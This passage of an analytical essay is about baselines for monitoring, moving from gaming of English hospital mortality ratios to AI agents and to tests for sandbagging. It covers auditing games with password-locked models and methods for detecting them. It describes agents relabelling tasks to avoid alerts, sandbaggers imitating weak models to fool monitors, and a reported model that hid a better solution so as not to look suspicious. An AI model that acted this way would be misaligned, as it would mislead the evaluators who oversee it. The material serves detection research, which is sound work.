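The monitor should instead report "no baseline" as a separate result. In this example, it would compare the other 940 sessions as usual and list the 60 migrations, with their 12 openings, for someone to review. It should also track the share of sessions without a baseline, because a month with few alerts is weak evidence that nothing went wrong if that share has risen from 1% to 30%. If the monitor falls back on a broader baseline, its report should name that baseline. Once reviewers have checked enough migrations, they can add them to the reference data so that migrations have their own baseline.

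## What if the monitored system influences the variable?

Statisticians estimate an English hospital's expected deaths from records written by the hospital's own staff. Staff can enter a code for palliative care, which is care for people whom doctors no longer expect to cure. In the mortality ratios of the 2000s, each use of the code raised the hospital's expected deaths. In 2008, three hospital trusts in the West Midlands suddenly began to use it much more often, and a public inquiry later heard long arguments about why.

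### Observed and expected deaths

Brian Jarman and Paul Aylin of Imperial College London developed the hospital standardised mortality ratio, or HSMR. A company they set up, Dr Foster Intelligence, began to rank hospitals by it in 2001. The ratio is

HSMR = 100 × (observed deaths / expected deaths).

Most hospitals score between 75 and 120, according to *Rigging the Death Rate*, a 2013 essay in the London Review of Books. The expected number of deaths is the sum of each patient's risk of dying in hospital, which a national model estimates from diagnosis, age, sex, social deprivation and type of admission (emergency or planned). The deaths are the behaviour score, and the patients' characteristics are the context variables.

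A hospital cannot change its patients' ages, but it decides how to describe their illnesses. After a patient's stay ends, a clerk called a clinical coder translates the doctors' notes into standard codes. Coders can therefore already see whether the patient survived when they record much of the context.

In an invented example, a hospital admits 5,000 patients, each with an estimated 4% risk of dying. The expected number of deaths is 200, but 240 patients die, so the ratio is 120. Suppose the palliative code raises a patient's estimated risk to 60%, and coders add it to the records of 80 patients who died. Expected deaths rise by 80 × (0.60 − 0.04), or about 45, and the ratio falls to 98, even though the same patients died after the same care.

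Adjusting for palliative care made sense. Doctors cannot save patients who come into hospital to die, and more people do that in places without a hospice. An unadjusted ratio would penalise hospitals for the lack of other services nearby.

### The coding surge of 2008

Mid Staffordshire, the trust that ran Stafford Hospital, had an HSMR of 127 in the guide that Dr Foster published in April 2007, the fourth worst in the country. The trust responded by investigating its coding. Staff reviewed nine of the 14 deaths coded as fainting and changed the diagnosis in six. They reviewed six of the 11 deaths coded as abdominal pain and changed all six. They did not check whether those patients had received poor treatment.

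In March 2008 the regulator, the Healthcare Commission, announced an investigation of the trust. The share of the trust's deaths with a palliative code rose from zero in the last quarter of 2007 to 34% in the third quarter of 2008, and its HSMR fell below 100 for the first time since 1997.

Two nearby trusts made similar changes. The trade journal HSJ reported in 2011 that by the third quarter of 2008 the share coded as palliative was about 30% at Mid Staffordshire, almost 40% at George Eliot and 78% at Walsall. HSJ described these as shares of patients, but they appear to be shares of deaths, as in the London Review of Books. Across England, 5% of hospital deaths had the code in 2007–08.

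Jarman told the inquiry that such figures would make sense only if the three trusts had become "terminal care hospitals overnight". The national rules had changed in 2007 to allow the code for more patients with incurable conditions, but he pointed out that the three trusts reacted a year later, when the investigation at Mid Staffordshire began. He called this a "concerted effort" that in effect removed deaths from the trusts' records.

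The trusts gave more ordinary explanations. Walsall told the inquiry that a 2007 review had found the code underused, and that coders then misread an instruction to correct this and applied the code to patients who should not have had it. George Eliot maintained that its increase was in line with the national one. Mid Staffordshire's coding manager had started to code every death herself, and the trust attributed the change to better records and better care for dying patients.

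Use of the code had also risen sharply before for an innocent reason. CHKS, a competitor of Dr Foster, had advised the Medway trust in Kent that it was underusing the code. Within three months, the share of Medway's deaths given the code went from zero to 40%, and the trust's HSMR fell dramatically.

The inquiry found no evidence of deliberate manipulation but could not rule out gaming. It concluded that a poor ratio should prompt a review of care, but that a good ratio offers little reassurance unless someone independent has checked the data. That conclusion holds whatever the trusts' motives were, because a misread instruction at Walsall would have raised the expected deaths as much as fraud would.

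### A favourable rating for a failing hospital

Dr Foster's 2009 guide rated Mid Staffordshire the ninth safest trust in England and one of the five most improved. At about the same time, the new regulator, the Care Quality Commission, called the trust "appalling" (Hawkes, 2010, *Patient coding and the ratings game*).

The trust's mortality ratio for patients with a broken hip was 19.87, less than half that of any other hospital in the guide's top 30. The national death rate for this injury is around 10% and had changed little in decades. When Hawkes asked about the figure, the trust attributed it to "substantially improved coding procedures", according to Straight Statistics' *The coding maze*.

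The coding manager told the inquiry how this could happen. Some patients with a broken hip stayed in hospital for a long time with pneumonia, and coders then recorded pneumonia as the main diagnosis.

The effect can be large. Suppose 100 patients arrive with broken hips and the model predicts 10 deaths. Twenty develop pneumonia on the ward, and eight of them die, along with two of the other 80. If coders move the pneumonia patients to another diagnosis, the hip group has two deaths against eight predicted, a ratio of 25 on a scale where 100 means deaths match the prediction. If the model gives pneumonia patients a 25% risk, it predicts five deaths among the 20 who moved. The two groups together still have 10 deaths, but the predicted total has risen from 10 to 13.

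If poor nursing caused some of the pneumonia, the diagnosis is a mediator. The model then treats a result of bad care as a reason the patient was likely to die.

### How much of the improvement came from coding?

The same question arose for the whole country, because mortality ratios were falling almost everywhere. In *Hospital standardised mortality ratios and their use as a measure of quality*, Robinson (2010) examined five years of English data using a similar ratio produced by his employer, CHKS. The ratio fell by about half, but deaths in hospital barely changed, going from 225,439 in 2004–05 to 222,738 in 2008–09. Patients' average predicted risk rose by a third, as did the average number of diagnosis codes per patient, from about three to four. Deaths with a palliative code rose from under 400 a month to more than 1,800.

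Robinson concluded that deeper coding explained the fall, but his figures do not quite support that. With deaths unchanged, a rise of one third in predicted risk lowers the ratio by only a quarter. For the ratio to halve, the number of patients would also have to grow by half. Jarman explained the higher risks differently, saying that hospitals were treating milder cases as day patients or in the community, so those who stayed were sicker.

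Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues (2013) made a more careful estimate in *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?*. They used the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI), which was then new and also counts deaths within 30 days of discharge. They fitted one model to all the data from April 2005 to September 2010, so a given kind of patient had the same expected risk throughout. The official figures did not allow this comparison because statisticians recalculated the weights every quarter. Figures with a recalculated baseline can show which hospitals do worse than others, but they hide a change that affects all hospitals.

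With the fixed model, the indicator fell by 24%, from 112 to 85. Observed deaths fell from 4.7 to 4.0 per 100 admissions, while expected deaths rose from 3.9 to 4.5. The share of patients with recorded comorbidities (other illnesses) had grown from 26% to 35%. When Jacques and colleagues removed comorbidities from the model, the indicator fell by only 18%, so about a quarter of the measured improvement depended on them. Some of that quarter may be genuine, since patients may have become sicker, but the researchers thought better recording was the more likely cause of the rise in comorbidities.

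Care at Mid Staffordshire may also have improved, from a very poor level, at the same time as the coding changed. In their results, the trust's SHMI fell by about 4.4 points a quarter, and it was the only trust with an improvement outside the 99.9% limits. The SHMI makes no adjustment for palliative care, so that code cannot explain the fall. Changes in other codes might, but in Jarman's own figures for 2007 to 2009, observed deaths fell by 130 while expected deaths rose by only 50.

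Canada began publishing hospital ratios in November 2007, which allowed a comparison of coding before and after. The Canadian method excludes patients whose main diagnosis is palliative care instead of giving them a higher risk, which can have an even larger effect. In the invented hospital with 240 deaths, removing the 80 patients would leave 160 deaths against 197 expected, a ratio of 81.

In *Trends in Canadian hospital standardised mortality ratios and palliative care coding 2004–2010*, Chong, Nguyen and Wilcox analysed 12.6 million hospital discharges. Between 2004–06 and 2008–10, the national mortality ratio fell by 8.55 points, while palliative coding rose by almost 49 points on an index that started at 100 and was adjusted for patients' age, cancer and other characteristics. If palliative patients were put back into the ratio, which the researchers did in several ways, it would have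 fallen by 6.35 points at most and might have risen slightly. They roughly estimated that coding accounted for at least a quarter of the improvement.

Publication may not have caused most of the change in coding. New national guidelines on the palliative code came out in 2006, shortly before the plan to publish, and Chong and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two. The share of patients with a palliative code rose from 1.67% to 3.40% in hospitals whose ratios became public, and from 1.78% to 3.18% in the others, which were generally smaller. The rise was 0.33 percentage points larger in the first group, about a fifth of that group's total rise, which gives some indication of how much publication contributed.

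A few hospitals were affected much more than the average. Of the 84 with public ratios, six scored at least 10 points worse when the researchers included palliative patients, and those six used the palliative code far more than the rest.

### Leaving the code out of the baseline

Disputes in England over these ratios led to a national review, which proposed the SHMI, with companion figures to help people interpret it. The National Quality Board papers on the review also called for guidance on how to code palliative care. The SHMI first appeared in October 2011.

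NHS Digital's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026) confirms that the SHMI still makes no adjustment for palliative care, because trusts vary considerably in how they record it. Instead, the agency publishes the percentages of each trust's hospital stays and deaths that have a palliative care code. A trust can therefore no longer lower its own ratio by using the code more often, and anyone can see when its coding changes.

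This is unfair to hospitals that really do care for many dying patients. Their ratios will be higher than their quality of care warrants, and the companion figure gives a reason for caution but doesn't correct the ratio. The alternative, though, is a baseline that hospitals can influence.

The commercial HSMR eventually changed in the same way. Telstra Health, which now produces it, found that removing the palliative code made the model's predictions of deaths less accurate in every diagnosis group. It also compared two hospital organisations with similar numbers of septicaemia cases and found that the code was a major reason why one had many more expected deaths. In 2024 the company left the code out of a revised ratio, HSMR+, citing "potential inconsistencies and biases". Removing the code was reasonable even though it had improved the predictions, because some of its predictive power came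 from differences in how hospitals used it.

The whole revision moved nearly a third of trusts into a different performance band for 2022–23. The palliative code accounts for only part of that shift, because the revision also added a measure of frailty and a new comorbidity index.

Hospitals still influence some of the variables in the SHMI. The indicator adjusts for admission method, according to a companion page from NHS Digital (2026), because planned patients die less often than emergency ones. But a hospital can admit emergency patients whom it would once have treated and sent home. Stafford Hospital admitted many patients just before they reached the government's four-hour target for waits in its emergency department. If such patients are less ill than other emergency patients, they add more to the hospital's expected deaths than to its actual deaths.

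A change in record-keeping can also have the opposite effect. Some trusts now send their data on same-day emergency care to a different national dataset, which removes those patients from the SHMI. NHS Digital warns that this may increase a trust's score. It also advises caution about nine trusts with many invalid diagnosis codes.

### Predictions that change who gets treated

A monitored system can alter its own baseline without anyone changing a record. Feng and colleagues give the example of a readmission algorithm that makes one prediction for discharge with a follow-up appointment after five days and another for discharge without one. Clinicians see both predictions and decide whether to schedule the follow-up. If they trust the algorithm, its output determines which patients get follow-up, and therefore which of its predictions anyone can check.

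In an invented example, an algorithm predicts that 1,000 patients will not return if they go home without follow-up. The prediction is less reliable for some patients, and clinicians arrange follow-up for most of this higher-risk group anyway. The group's risk later rises, but the algorithm does not account for the change.

| Group | Patients | Sent home without follow-up | Risk without follow-up, at first | Risk without follow-up, later |
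|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 600 | 540 | 5% | 5% |
| Higher risk | 400 | 100 | 30% | 50% |

If all 1,000 patients went home without follow-up, the prediction would be right for 85% of them at first and 77% later. But the hospital can observe only the 640 who actually went home without follow-up, and the prediction is right for 91% of them at first and 88% later. The observed accuracy therefore falls by three points instead of eight and stays above 85%, so a monitor with a threshold of 85% would probably not raise an alert.

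The bias is in the opposite direction for patients the algorithm predicts will return. If staff act on its warnings and the follow-up works, many of these patients will stay well, and the predictions will look like mistakes. The hospital could then conclude that a useful algorithm was failing.

### Three criteria and two sources of data

Feng and colleagues compare three criteria for monitoring such an algorithm: average accuracy, accuracy within chosen subgroups, and a stricter requirement that the predicted risks not be overconfident for any kind of patient. Under this requirement, a predicted risk above 50% should not exceed the true risk by more than a small tolerance, and one below 50% should not fall short of the true risk by more than the same tolerance.

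They also compare two sources of data. In the observational version, clinicians choose the treatment as they normally would. In the interventional version, the hospital assigns follow-up at random, with known odds that can still favour the algorithm's advice.

To estimate average or subgroup accuracy, both versions weight each patient by one over the probability of the treatment they received. In the invented example, 90% of lower-risk patients went home without follow-up, so each of them counts as 1/0.9 patients. Each of the 100 higher-risk patients who went home without follow-up counts as four. The weighted sample again represents 600 lower-risk and 400 higher-risk patients, and the later accuracy comes out at the correct figure of 77%.

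With observational data, the hospital must estimate those probabilities in a separate study before monitoring begins. It must also assume that clinicians' choices depend only on recorded information, and that every kind of patient sometimes gets each treatment. The second assumption is another form of overlap. If clinicians gave follow-up to all 400 higher-risk patients, weighting could not estimate what would have happened to them without it. Overlap is more likely to fail in this way when the algorithm is accurate and clinicians follow it closely.

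The overconfidence criterion does not need the weights. It compares each patient's outcome with the risk the algorithm predicted for the treatment that patient received. If the algorithm still predicts 5% and 30% in the example, its predictions imply that 57 of the 640 patients will return, but 77 do. The 20 extra returns are all among the 100 higher-risk patients. Using the criterion still requires assuming that clinicians did not act on unrecorded information, unless the hospital assigns treatment at random.

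Feng and colleagues tested the methods with simulated patients. They introduced a fault after the 500th patient and varied its size and which treatment and patients it affected, for 12 settings in all. They set each monitor to have at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

The monitor that ignored the feedback was the fastest of all when the fault affected every patient, but it could be among the slowest in other settings. Measured accuracy among patients expected to return had already dropped substantially when clinicians began to use the algorithm, before there was any fault, so the monitor's fast alarms were not a sign that it worked well. Such a monitor can raise too many false alarms or too few, depending on whom clinicians treat.

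Among the methods that corrected for feedback, the overconfidence criterion consistently detected faults best, and its advantage was largest when a fault was small or affected few patients. Random assignment helped less than one might expect. It sped up detection of faults that affected patients with follow-up, because more patients then received follow-up, but slowed detection of faults that affected patients without it. For the overconfidence criterion, the two sources of data gave similar results.

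Feng and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to monitor this algorithm using that criterion and ordinary observational data. But the simulated clinicians acted only on recorded information, and real clinicians may also use information that isn't recorded. An alarm could also mean that the predictions were poorly calibrated from the start, so the hospital might need to recalibrate the algorithm first.

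### Variables that an agent sets itself

An AI agent can influence its baseline in both ways, by describing its own work and by affecting which parts of that work people check. The earlier example of an agent tagging its own steps was of the first kind, as was Richard and colleagues' proposal to condition on an agent's accumulated memory. All the examples below are invented.

**Task labels.** Suppose a company compares an agent's failures with the number expected for tasks of the same difficulty, and the agent rates each task's difficulty when it finishes. In the reference month, it rates 200 of 1,000 tasks as hard. It fails half of those and 5% of the rest, for 140 failures. Later, it rates 300 of 1,000 tasks as hard and fails 185 in total. The expected number of failures is 150 + 35 = 185, so the ratio of observed to expected failures is 100%. The agent may have been given more hard tasks,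 or it may have become careless and rated tasks as hard after they went wrong.

The remedy in the SHMI would be to leave the agent's rating out of the baseline, which gives a ratio of 132, and also report the rise in hard tasks from 20% to 30%. The company could also have someone else rate each task from the user's request before the agent starts. This keeps the benefit of conditioning on difficulty, unless the agent wrote the request, as it may have if it delegates work to other agents.

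**Stated uncertainty.** An agent's stated confidence often determines what people review, much as the readmission algorithm determines who gets follow-up. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to a program and reports low confidence in 100 of them. Reviewers check only those 100 and find 30 errors. If the error rate among the other 900 rises from 5% to 20%, total errors rise from 75 to 210, but reviewers still find 30.

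Here the company can create interventional data with little extra work by also reviewing a random tenth of the confident changes. Those 90 changes would contain about 4.5 errors at first and 18 later, and each error found would count as ten in the estimated total. The agent must not be able to tell which changes reviewers will check.

Comparing only sessions that used the same tools can hide a change in how the agent chooses its tools. This comparison adjusts for the fact that an agent that can use a command line will delete more files than one restricted to a text editor. If a new version turns to the command line for work the editor could do, its extra deletions will therefore look normal. The company could withhold the command line from a random share of the sessions that do not need it. Among these sessions, the difference in deletions between those with and without access would measure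 the effect of access, regardless of which tool the agent would have chosen.

Long reports give an agent more chances to make mistakes, so an operator might count unsupported claims per 1,000 words. An agent that makes six such claims in 2,000 words has a rate of three. If it later makes 12 in 6,000 words, its rate falls to two, even though readers receive twice as many unsupported claims. Counting them per task avoids this problem but makes an agent look worse when users ask for longer reports. Adjusting for a length the user specified in advance would be safer than adjusting for the length the agent produced.

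The monitor's own alarms can distort its record in the same way. Suppose it warns that 100 sessions will destroy data, staff stop 90 of them, and five of the remaining ten do destroy data. Then 5% of all its warnings came true, compared with 50% among the sessions that staff let continue. Even 50% probably understates the monitor's accuracy, because staff would have stopped the most alarming sessions first.

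All of this can happen without the agent intending to deceive. A developer who compares several versions of an agent and releases the one with the fewest alerts will tend to favour versions that rate more tasks as hard or write longer answers. Training the agent to avoid alerts could have the same effect. As with the hospitals, the records of the expected value could then improve for years before anyone established whether the behaviour had improved too.

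## What should a suspected sandbagger's scores be compared with?

A test for sandbagging needs an estimate of what the model would score at full effort, preferably based on a measure that the model has not also lowered.

Whether a model appears to be sandbagging can depend on the baseline its score is compared with. Researchers trained a model called Cedar to hide some of its ability. It scored 37% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives most of the scores needed to judge that result. The prediction from another test is a rough calculation, explained later in this section.

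| Baseline | Expected score | Cedar's 37% in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing among four options | 25% | 12 points higher |
| A weaker model known to be benign | 30% | 7 points higher |
| Prediction from Cedar's score on another test | about 40% | 3 points lower |
| The model before the researchers modified it | 49% | 12 points lower |
| Cedar after training on one correct demonstration | 54% | 17 points lower |

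When the researchers unlocked Cedar's hidden ability, it scored 45%, so it had been underperforming by about 8 points. None of the baselines gives that figure, and two of them make Cedar look better than expected.

### An auditing game with five models

Cedar comes from an exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic published in December 2025. A red team prepared five models and chose five tests: general reasoning, programming, hacking challenges, GPQA Diamond and tic-tac-toe. A blue team then had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

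Two of the models were sandbaggers, which the red team had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. The red team had to show that the password raised their score on at least one test by at least 10 percentage points. The other three were benign decoys, which could score at most five points below the models they came from on any test in the game. Two decoys and one sandbagger had odd habits that did not affect their accuracy.

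The blue team could compare the suspects with a small model it knew to be benign, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. To simulate an audit of a single unfamiliar model, the rules stopped the team from comparing the suspects with one another or working out which models they came from. In phase one, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

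| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of the small reference model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in phase one (Oak) and two in phase two (Cedar and Maple). It would have got three right by calling every model benign. After phase one, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its percentages, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a benign model.

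A misleading context variable can produce a false alarm, as it did with Yew. The red team made Yew by adding layers to the small reference model that only made it look larger. Yew scored 63% on the reasoning test and 40% on programming, close to the reference model's 61% and 39%. The blue team expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size, so it found ordinary mistakes suspicious.

### Why a weaker model is a poor standard

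The red team trained both sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. This defeated black-box comparison, which uses only a model's outputs. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker, honest model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts.

The evidence that an output provides depends on a ratio:

P(output | sandbagging) / P(output | honest but weak).

If a sandbagger imitates a weak model perfectly, the ratio is 1 for every output, and reading more transcripts does not help. Cedar's imitation was imperfect, but its errors did not look suspicious, because it beat the reference model by 5 to 14 points on four of the five tests, as a slightly better honest model might. Comparing Cedar with the reference model could show how its scores differed from a weak model's, but could not reveal what Cedar was able to do.

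An easier trial game shows what such a comparison can catch. One sandbagger in that game, Tarun, had learned from examples of deliberate mistakes. Its code contained pointless errors, such as dropping the last row of a table, that an honest model would be unlikely to make. The blue team gave it a 91% chance of sandbagging.

A model that is weaker overall may also be better at a particular task. The small reference model won or drew 97% of its tic-tac-toe games, while the decoys Maple and Baobab won or drew 5% and 28%. Both decoys therefore appeared to be sandbagging, but the models they came from had scored only 4% and 18%, respectively.

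Researchers can specify mathematically how an incompetent model would behave, instead of using a real one. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) simulates an agent that faces 50 tests of dangerous ability. On each test it chooses one of five actions, which earn between 2.4 and 78.4 points on average. If its total reaches a safety threshold, the evaluators shut it down. Otherwise they release it, and it can keep earning points without supervision. An agent that maximises its total points will therefore hold back during the tests.

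The researchers assume that an honestly incompetent agent always takes the weakest action. They compare the probability of a sequence of scores under that assumption with its probability under the best sandbagging strategy. With a threshold of 500 points, this test separated the two kinds of agent almost perfectly in simulations. With a threshold of 100 points and 100 unsupervised steps after release, it was almost useless, because to pass such a strict evaluation the sandbagger has to take the weakest action nearly every time, as the incompetent agent does.

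The test also requires evaluators to know both strategies in advance. A real model with uneven abilities might match neither, and Dyer and colleagues note that an advanced agent could change its strategy to avoid the test.

### Scores below chance

Random guessing gives a baseline that a model cannot change. Neuropsychologists use this baseline to detect people who fake memory loss. Suppose a patient sees 100 pictures and must later pick each one from a pair. Someone with no memory of them would get about 50 right. The probability of getting 35 or fewer by guessing is about 0.0018, so a patient who scores 35 probably recognised many of the pictures and deliberately chose the wrong answers.

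Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this on three small language models, using multiple-choice questions with ten options. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, which gives 12 combinations of model and subject. By guessing, a model would get 50 of 500 right on average, with a standard deviation of

√(500 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6.7.

To allow for 12 separate tests, Cacioli divided an error rate of 1% by 12 to get 0.00083. The probability of getting 30 or fewer answers right by chance is 0.00100, and the probability of getting 29 or fewer right is 0.00055. A model therefore had to get at most 29 answers right (5.8%) to count as significantly below chance.

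A model has to know a lot to score that far below chance. Suppose it knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. At full effort it scores k + 0.1(1 − k), and if it avoids every answer it knows, it scores 0.1(1 − k). To get down to 5.8%, it must know 42% of the answers, so it would score about 48% at full effort. A model that scores 27% at full effort would still get about 8% after avoiding every answer it knew. But partial knowledge can push the score lower, because a model that doesn't know the right answer may still recognise one that is clearly wrong.

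Cacioli told the models to deliberately perform as if they were much weaker. None of the 12 scores was significantly below chance, and even the lowest, 15.6%, was above it. Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction, but Llama 3 8B followed it. Its psychology score, for example, fell from 58% to 42%.

When told instead to choose the option least likely to be correct, Qwen and Phi scored as low as 2.4% and 3.0%. They could avoid right answers, but did not do so when told to underperform. In any case, a sandbagger imitating a weaker model does not need to score below chance. Cedar's 37% on four-option questions is well above the 25% expected by chance, so a test for below-chance scores would not flag it.

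Llama's wrong answers had a different pattern. When told to underperform, it chose option E or F for 58% of the questions. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), rotated the options so that each answer moved to a different letter. Llama chose E for 51% of questions before the rotation and 50% after it. It scored 72% when the right answer was at E, well above its honest average of 38%, and 4% when the right answer was at A.

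Evaluators can control this baseline because they decide where to put the right answers. If they spread those answers evenly over ten letters, a model that responds only to content should choose each letter about 10% of the time when it answers correctly. But honest models can favour certain letters too. In the first study, Phi chose J for 19% of questions without being told to underperform.

The pattern appeared clearly in only one model, under one explicit instruction. In the follow-up, Llama repeated the same letter after rotation on 37% of questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for confirmation. The overall distribution was much more stable than the individual answers. Cacioli warns that nobody knows how often other kinds of pressure would produce the same pattern, and that a more capable model might choose its mistakes by content.

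### Related tests and earlier versions

A model that does well on one test usually does well on similar ones, so a low score on just one of them is suspicious. In the trial game, Tarun beat the small reference model by about 30 points on hacking challenges but only about matched it on programming, where Tarun was sandbagging. The blue team counted this as evidence against Tarun.

The prediction fails if the model also sandbags on the related test. In the published scores, the small Llama model got 61% on the reasoning test and 21% on the hacking challenges. The larger Llama model, which the red team used to make both sandbaggers, got 89% and 56%. A straight line through these two results gives a rough prediction of the hacking score from any reasoning score, with the hacking score rising 1.25 points for each extra point on the reasoning test.

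| Model | Reasoning | Predicted hacking score | Actual | Apparent shortfall | Shortfall shown by the password |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 75% | 38% | 31% | 7 points | 27 points |
| Oak | 80% | 45% | 28% | 17 points | 13 points |
| Maple | 91% | 58% | 41% | 17 points | Not a sandbagger |

Cedar scored 75% on reasoning when it could have scored 90%. This lowered its predicted hacking score by nearly 19 points, which removed most of its 27-point shortfall. With 78 challenges, the remaining 7 points could easily be chance. Oak did not sandbag on reasoning, and its shortfall stands out at about three standard errors. But Maple, which is benign, falls just as far below its own predicted score. A line through two models is a crude predictor, and honest models differ in what they are good at.

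Earlier versions of the same model provide a more specific baseline. Cedar scored 25 points lower on hacking than the model it came from, which is hard to explain by chance. But ordinary training can also reduce a model's abilities. Baobab and Maple each lost 11 points on the hacking challenges when the red team taught them their harmless habits. The red team left those two results out of the game because it had no reliable way to show that a model had lost an ability rather than learned to hide it.

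Developers keep earlier versions of their models, but outside auditors may not get access to them. Taylor and colleagues think auditors might receive a version from before the last stages of training, but are unlikely to have one that is similarly capable and definitely benign. If a model began to sandbag early in training, its older versions' scores will be too low as well.

### The same model under other conditions

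Evaluators can also compare a model's scores with its own scores elsewhere, if they can find conditions in which its effort differs. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) calculates a sandbagging score by comparing a model's baseline results with its results in a condition meant to provoke sandbagging.

*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a stricter version in which researchers use only questions the model has already answered correctly in a plain condition. They then lead the model to believe that the test measures dangerous capabilities and that a high score would get it modified. Because the model has shown it can answer these questions, its expected score appears to be 100%.

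Lucky guesses lower the true expected score. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 four-option questions, guesses the other 400, and gets 100 of those right. The researchers keep the 700 questions it answered correctly. If the model guesses afresh on a second attempt, it gets the 600 right again but only about 25 of the 100, and scores 89%. The 11-point drop comes from guessing rather than sandbagging, and a second plain run would show a similar drop. The method also cannot detect a model that sandbags in the plain condition, because the questions it deliberately gets wrong are removed before the comparison.

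In the auditing game, the blue team looked for unexpected improvements under many prompts, including some, such as Bible verses, that should not have helped an honest model. But Yew and the reference model improved more than Cedar, and different models responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a misleading guide to normal improvement. The sandbaggers generally stood out only when Taylor and colleagues compared each model's improvement with that of the model it came from.

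After the game, the researchers also added random noise to the sandbaggers' weights, which can disrupt whatever makes a model underperform. The best score with noise was on average 9% higher than the score without it on tasks where the model was sandbagging, and 4% higher on other tasks. The improvement depended on how far the model's performance was below its original version's, whether or not the red team had intended the gap. Adding noise can therefore reveal that a model is underperforming, but not why.

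Measurements of a model's internal activity need a baseline too. The blue team used probes, simple classifiers that check that activity for signs of deception, and these correctly gave Cedar high scores. Maple's scores also looked suspicious compared with those from a small set of harmless conversations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.

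Asking a model whether it is sandbagging is unreliable, because ordinary models sometimes falsely confess. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models, including Cedar and Oak, 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. The unmodified large Llama model falsely confessed on three questions, and the small one on six.

### Training on one correct demonstration

The most effective comparison in the game was between a model and the same model after a little more training. For each test, the blue team repeatedly trained the suspect on a single example of another model, Claude Opus 4, solving a problem that the suspect usually failed. The team saved several versions during training and kept the one that scored highest on the whole test. The table shows scores before and after this training, including some from work the researchers did after the game.

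| Test | Cedar | Oak | Baobab | Maple | Yew | Small reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 75 → 92 | 80 → 87 | 92 → 92 | 91 → 91 | 63 → 69 | 61 → 71 |
| Programming | 44 → 53 | 53 → 59 | 53 → 55 | 57 → 57 | 40 → 40 | 39 → 47 |
| Hacking | 31 → 59 | 28 → 64 | – | – | 18 → 25 | 21 → 25 |
| GPQA Diamond | 37 → 54 | 49 → 54 | 55 → 65 | 49 → 54 | 26 → 35 | 30 → 36 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 59 → 100 | – | 28 → 98 | 5 → 59 | – | 97 → 100 |

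On every test where Cedar or Oak was sandbagging, training on one demonstration raised its score above the level the password unlocked. The blue team caught Cedar this way in phase two. The team ran out of time to train Yew at all, or to train any model on the hacking challenges, the only test that could have exposed Oak.

The demonstration had to come from the right test. Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, improved by 17 points on the hacking challenges after training on a GPQA answer, but Oak did not improve on them after training on demonstrations from other tests. Improving on a test other than the one demonstrated did not prove sandbagging, because a programming demonstration raised the benign reference model's reasoning score by 10 points.

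### How much should a benign model improve?

Benign models also improved, so the comparison needs both an expected score and an expected gain. The three decoys and the small reference model gained between 0 and 10 points on tests other than tic-tac-toe, with a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 3.8. A limit three standard deviations above the mean would be about 16 points. Cedar exceeds this limit on three tests and Oak exceeds it on the hacking challenges, with no false alarms.

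That limit is easier to set after the game. During the game, the blue team saw the reference model gain 10 points on reasoning and Baobab gain 10 on GPQA, and still suspected Baobab. The 14 benign gains come from only four models, and two of Cedar's gains exceed the limit by less than one point. A model hiding only five or ten points of ability would be hard to tell from an honest one.

Part of a benign gain is real improvement, since the demonstration may teach the model to format its answers or use its tools correctly. But in tic-tac-toe the opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves. Baobab's 70-point gain is therefore evidence of a flaw in the test, not of hidden ability.

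Another part of the gain can come from keeping the best of several versions. On a test of 200 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If training changed nothing and the errors were independent, the best of five versions would still appear to gain about 4 points on average. Evaluators can avoid this by using half of the questions to choose the version and the other half to measure its gain.

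The expected gain also depends on the starting point, since a model at 92% can gain at most eight points. The fairest comparison is with benign models that start at a similar level, have had similar earlier training and receive the same demonstration. The earlier training matters because a demonstration may repair damage it caused by accident. Oak gained 36 points on the hacking challenges after the demonstration, although its password raised its score by only 13. Even with the password, Oak scored 15 points below its original model because of the red team's training, and the demonstration may have recovered some of that loss.

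Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on demonstrations from the tests. The score after training is useful for decisions about safeguards whether the model had been sandbagging or had misunderstood the format. But password-locked models may be easier to restore to full performance than models that sandbag for reasons of their own, which might perform well on the training examples and continue to underperform elsewhere. Open-ended research tasks may also have no correct demonstration to train on.

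### What one developer compared in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a search for signs of sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities. Another Claude model graded how suspicious each transcript was, and a researcher reviewed the top 20. One contained behaviour related to sandbagging. The model had found a way to cheat and chose a less accurate solution over a nearly perfect one because the better one would look suspicious.

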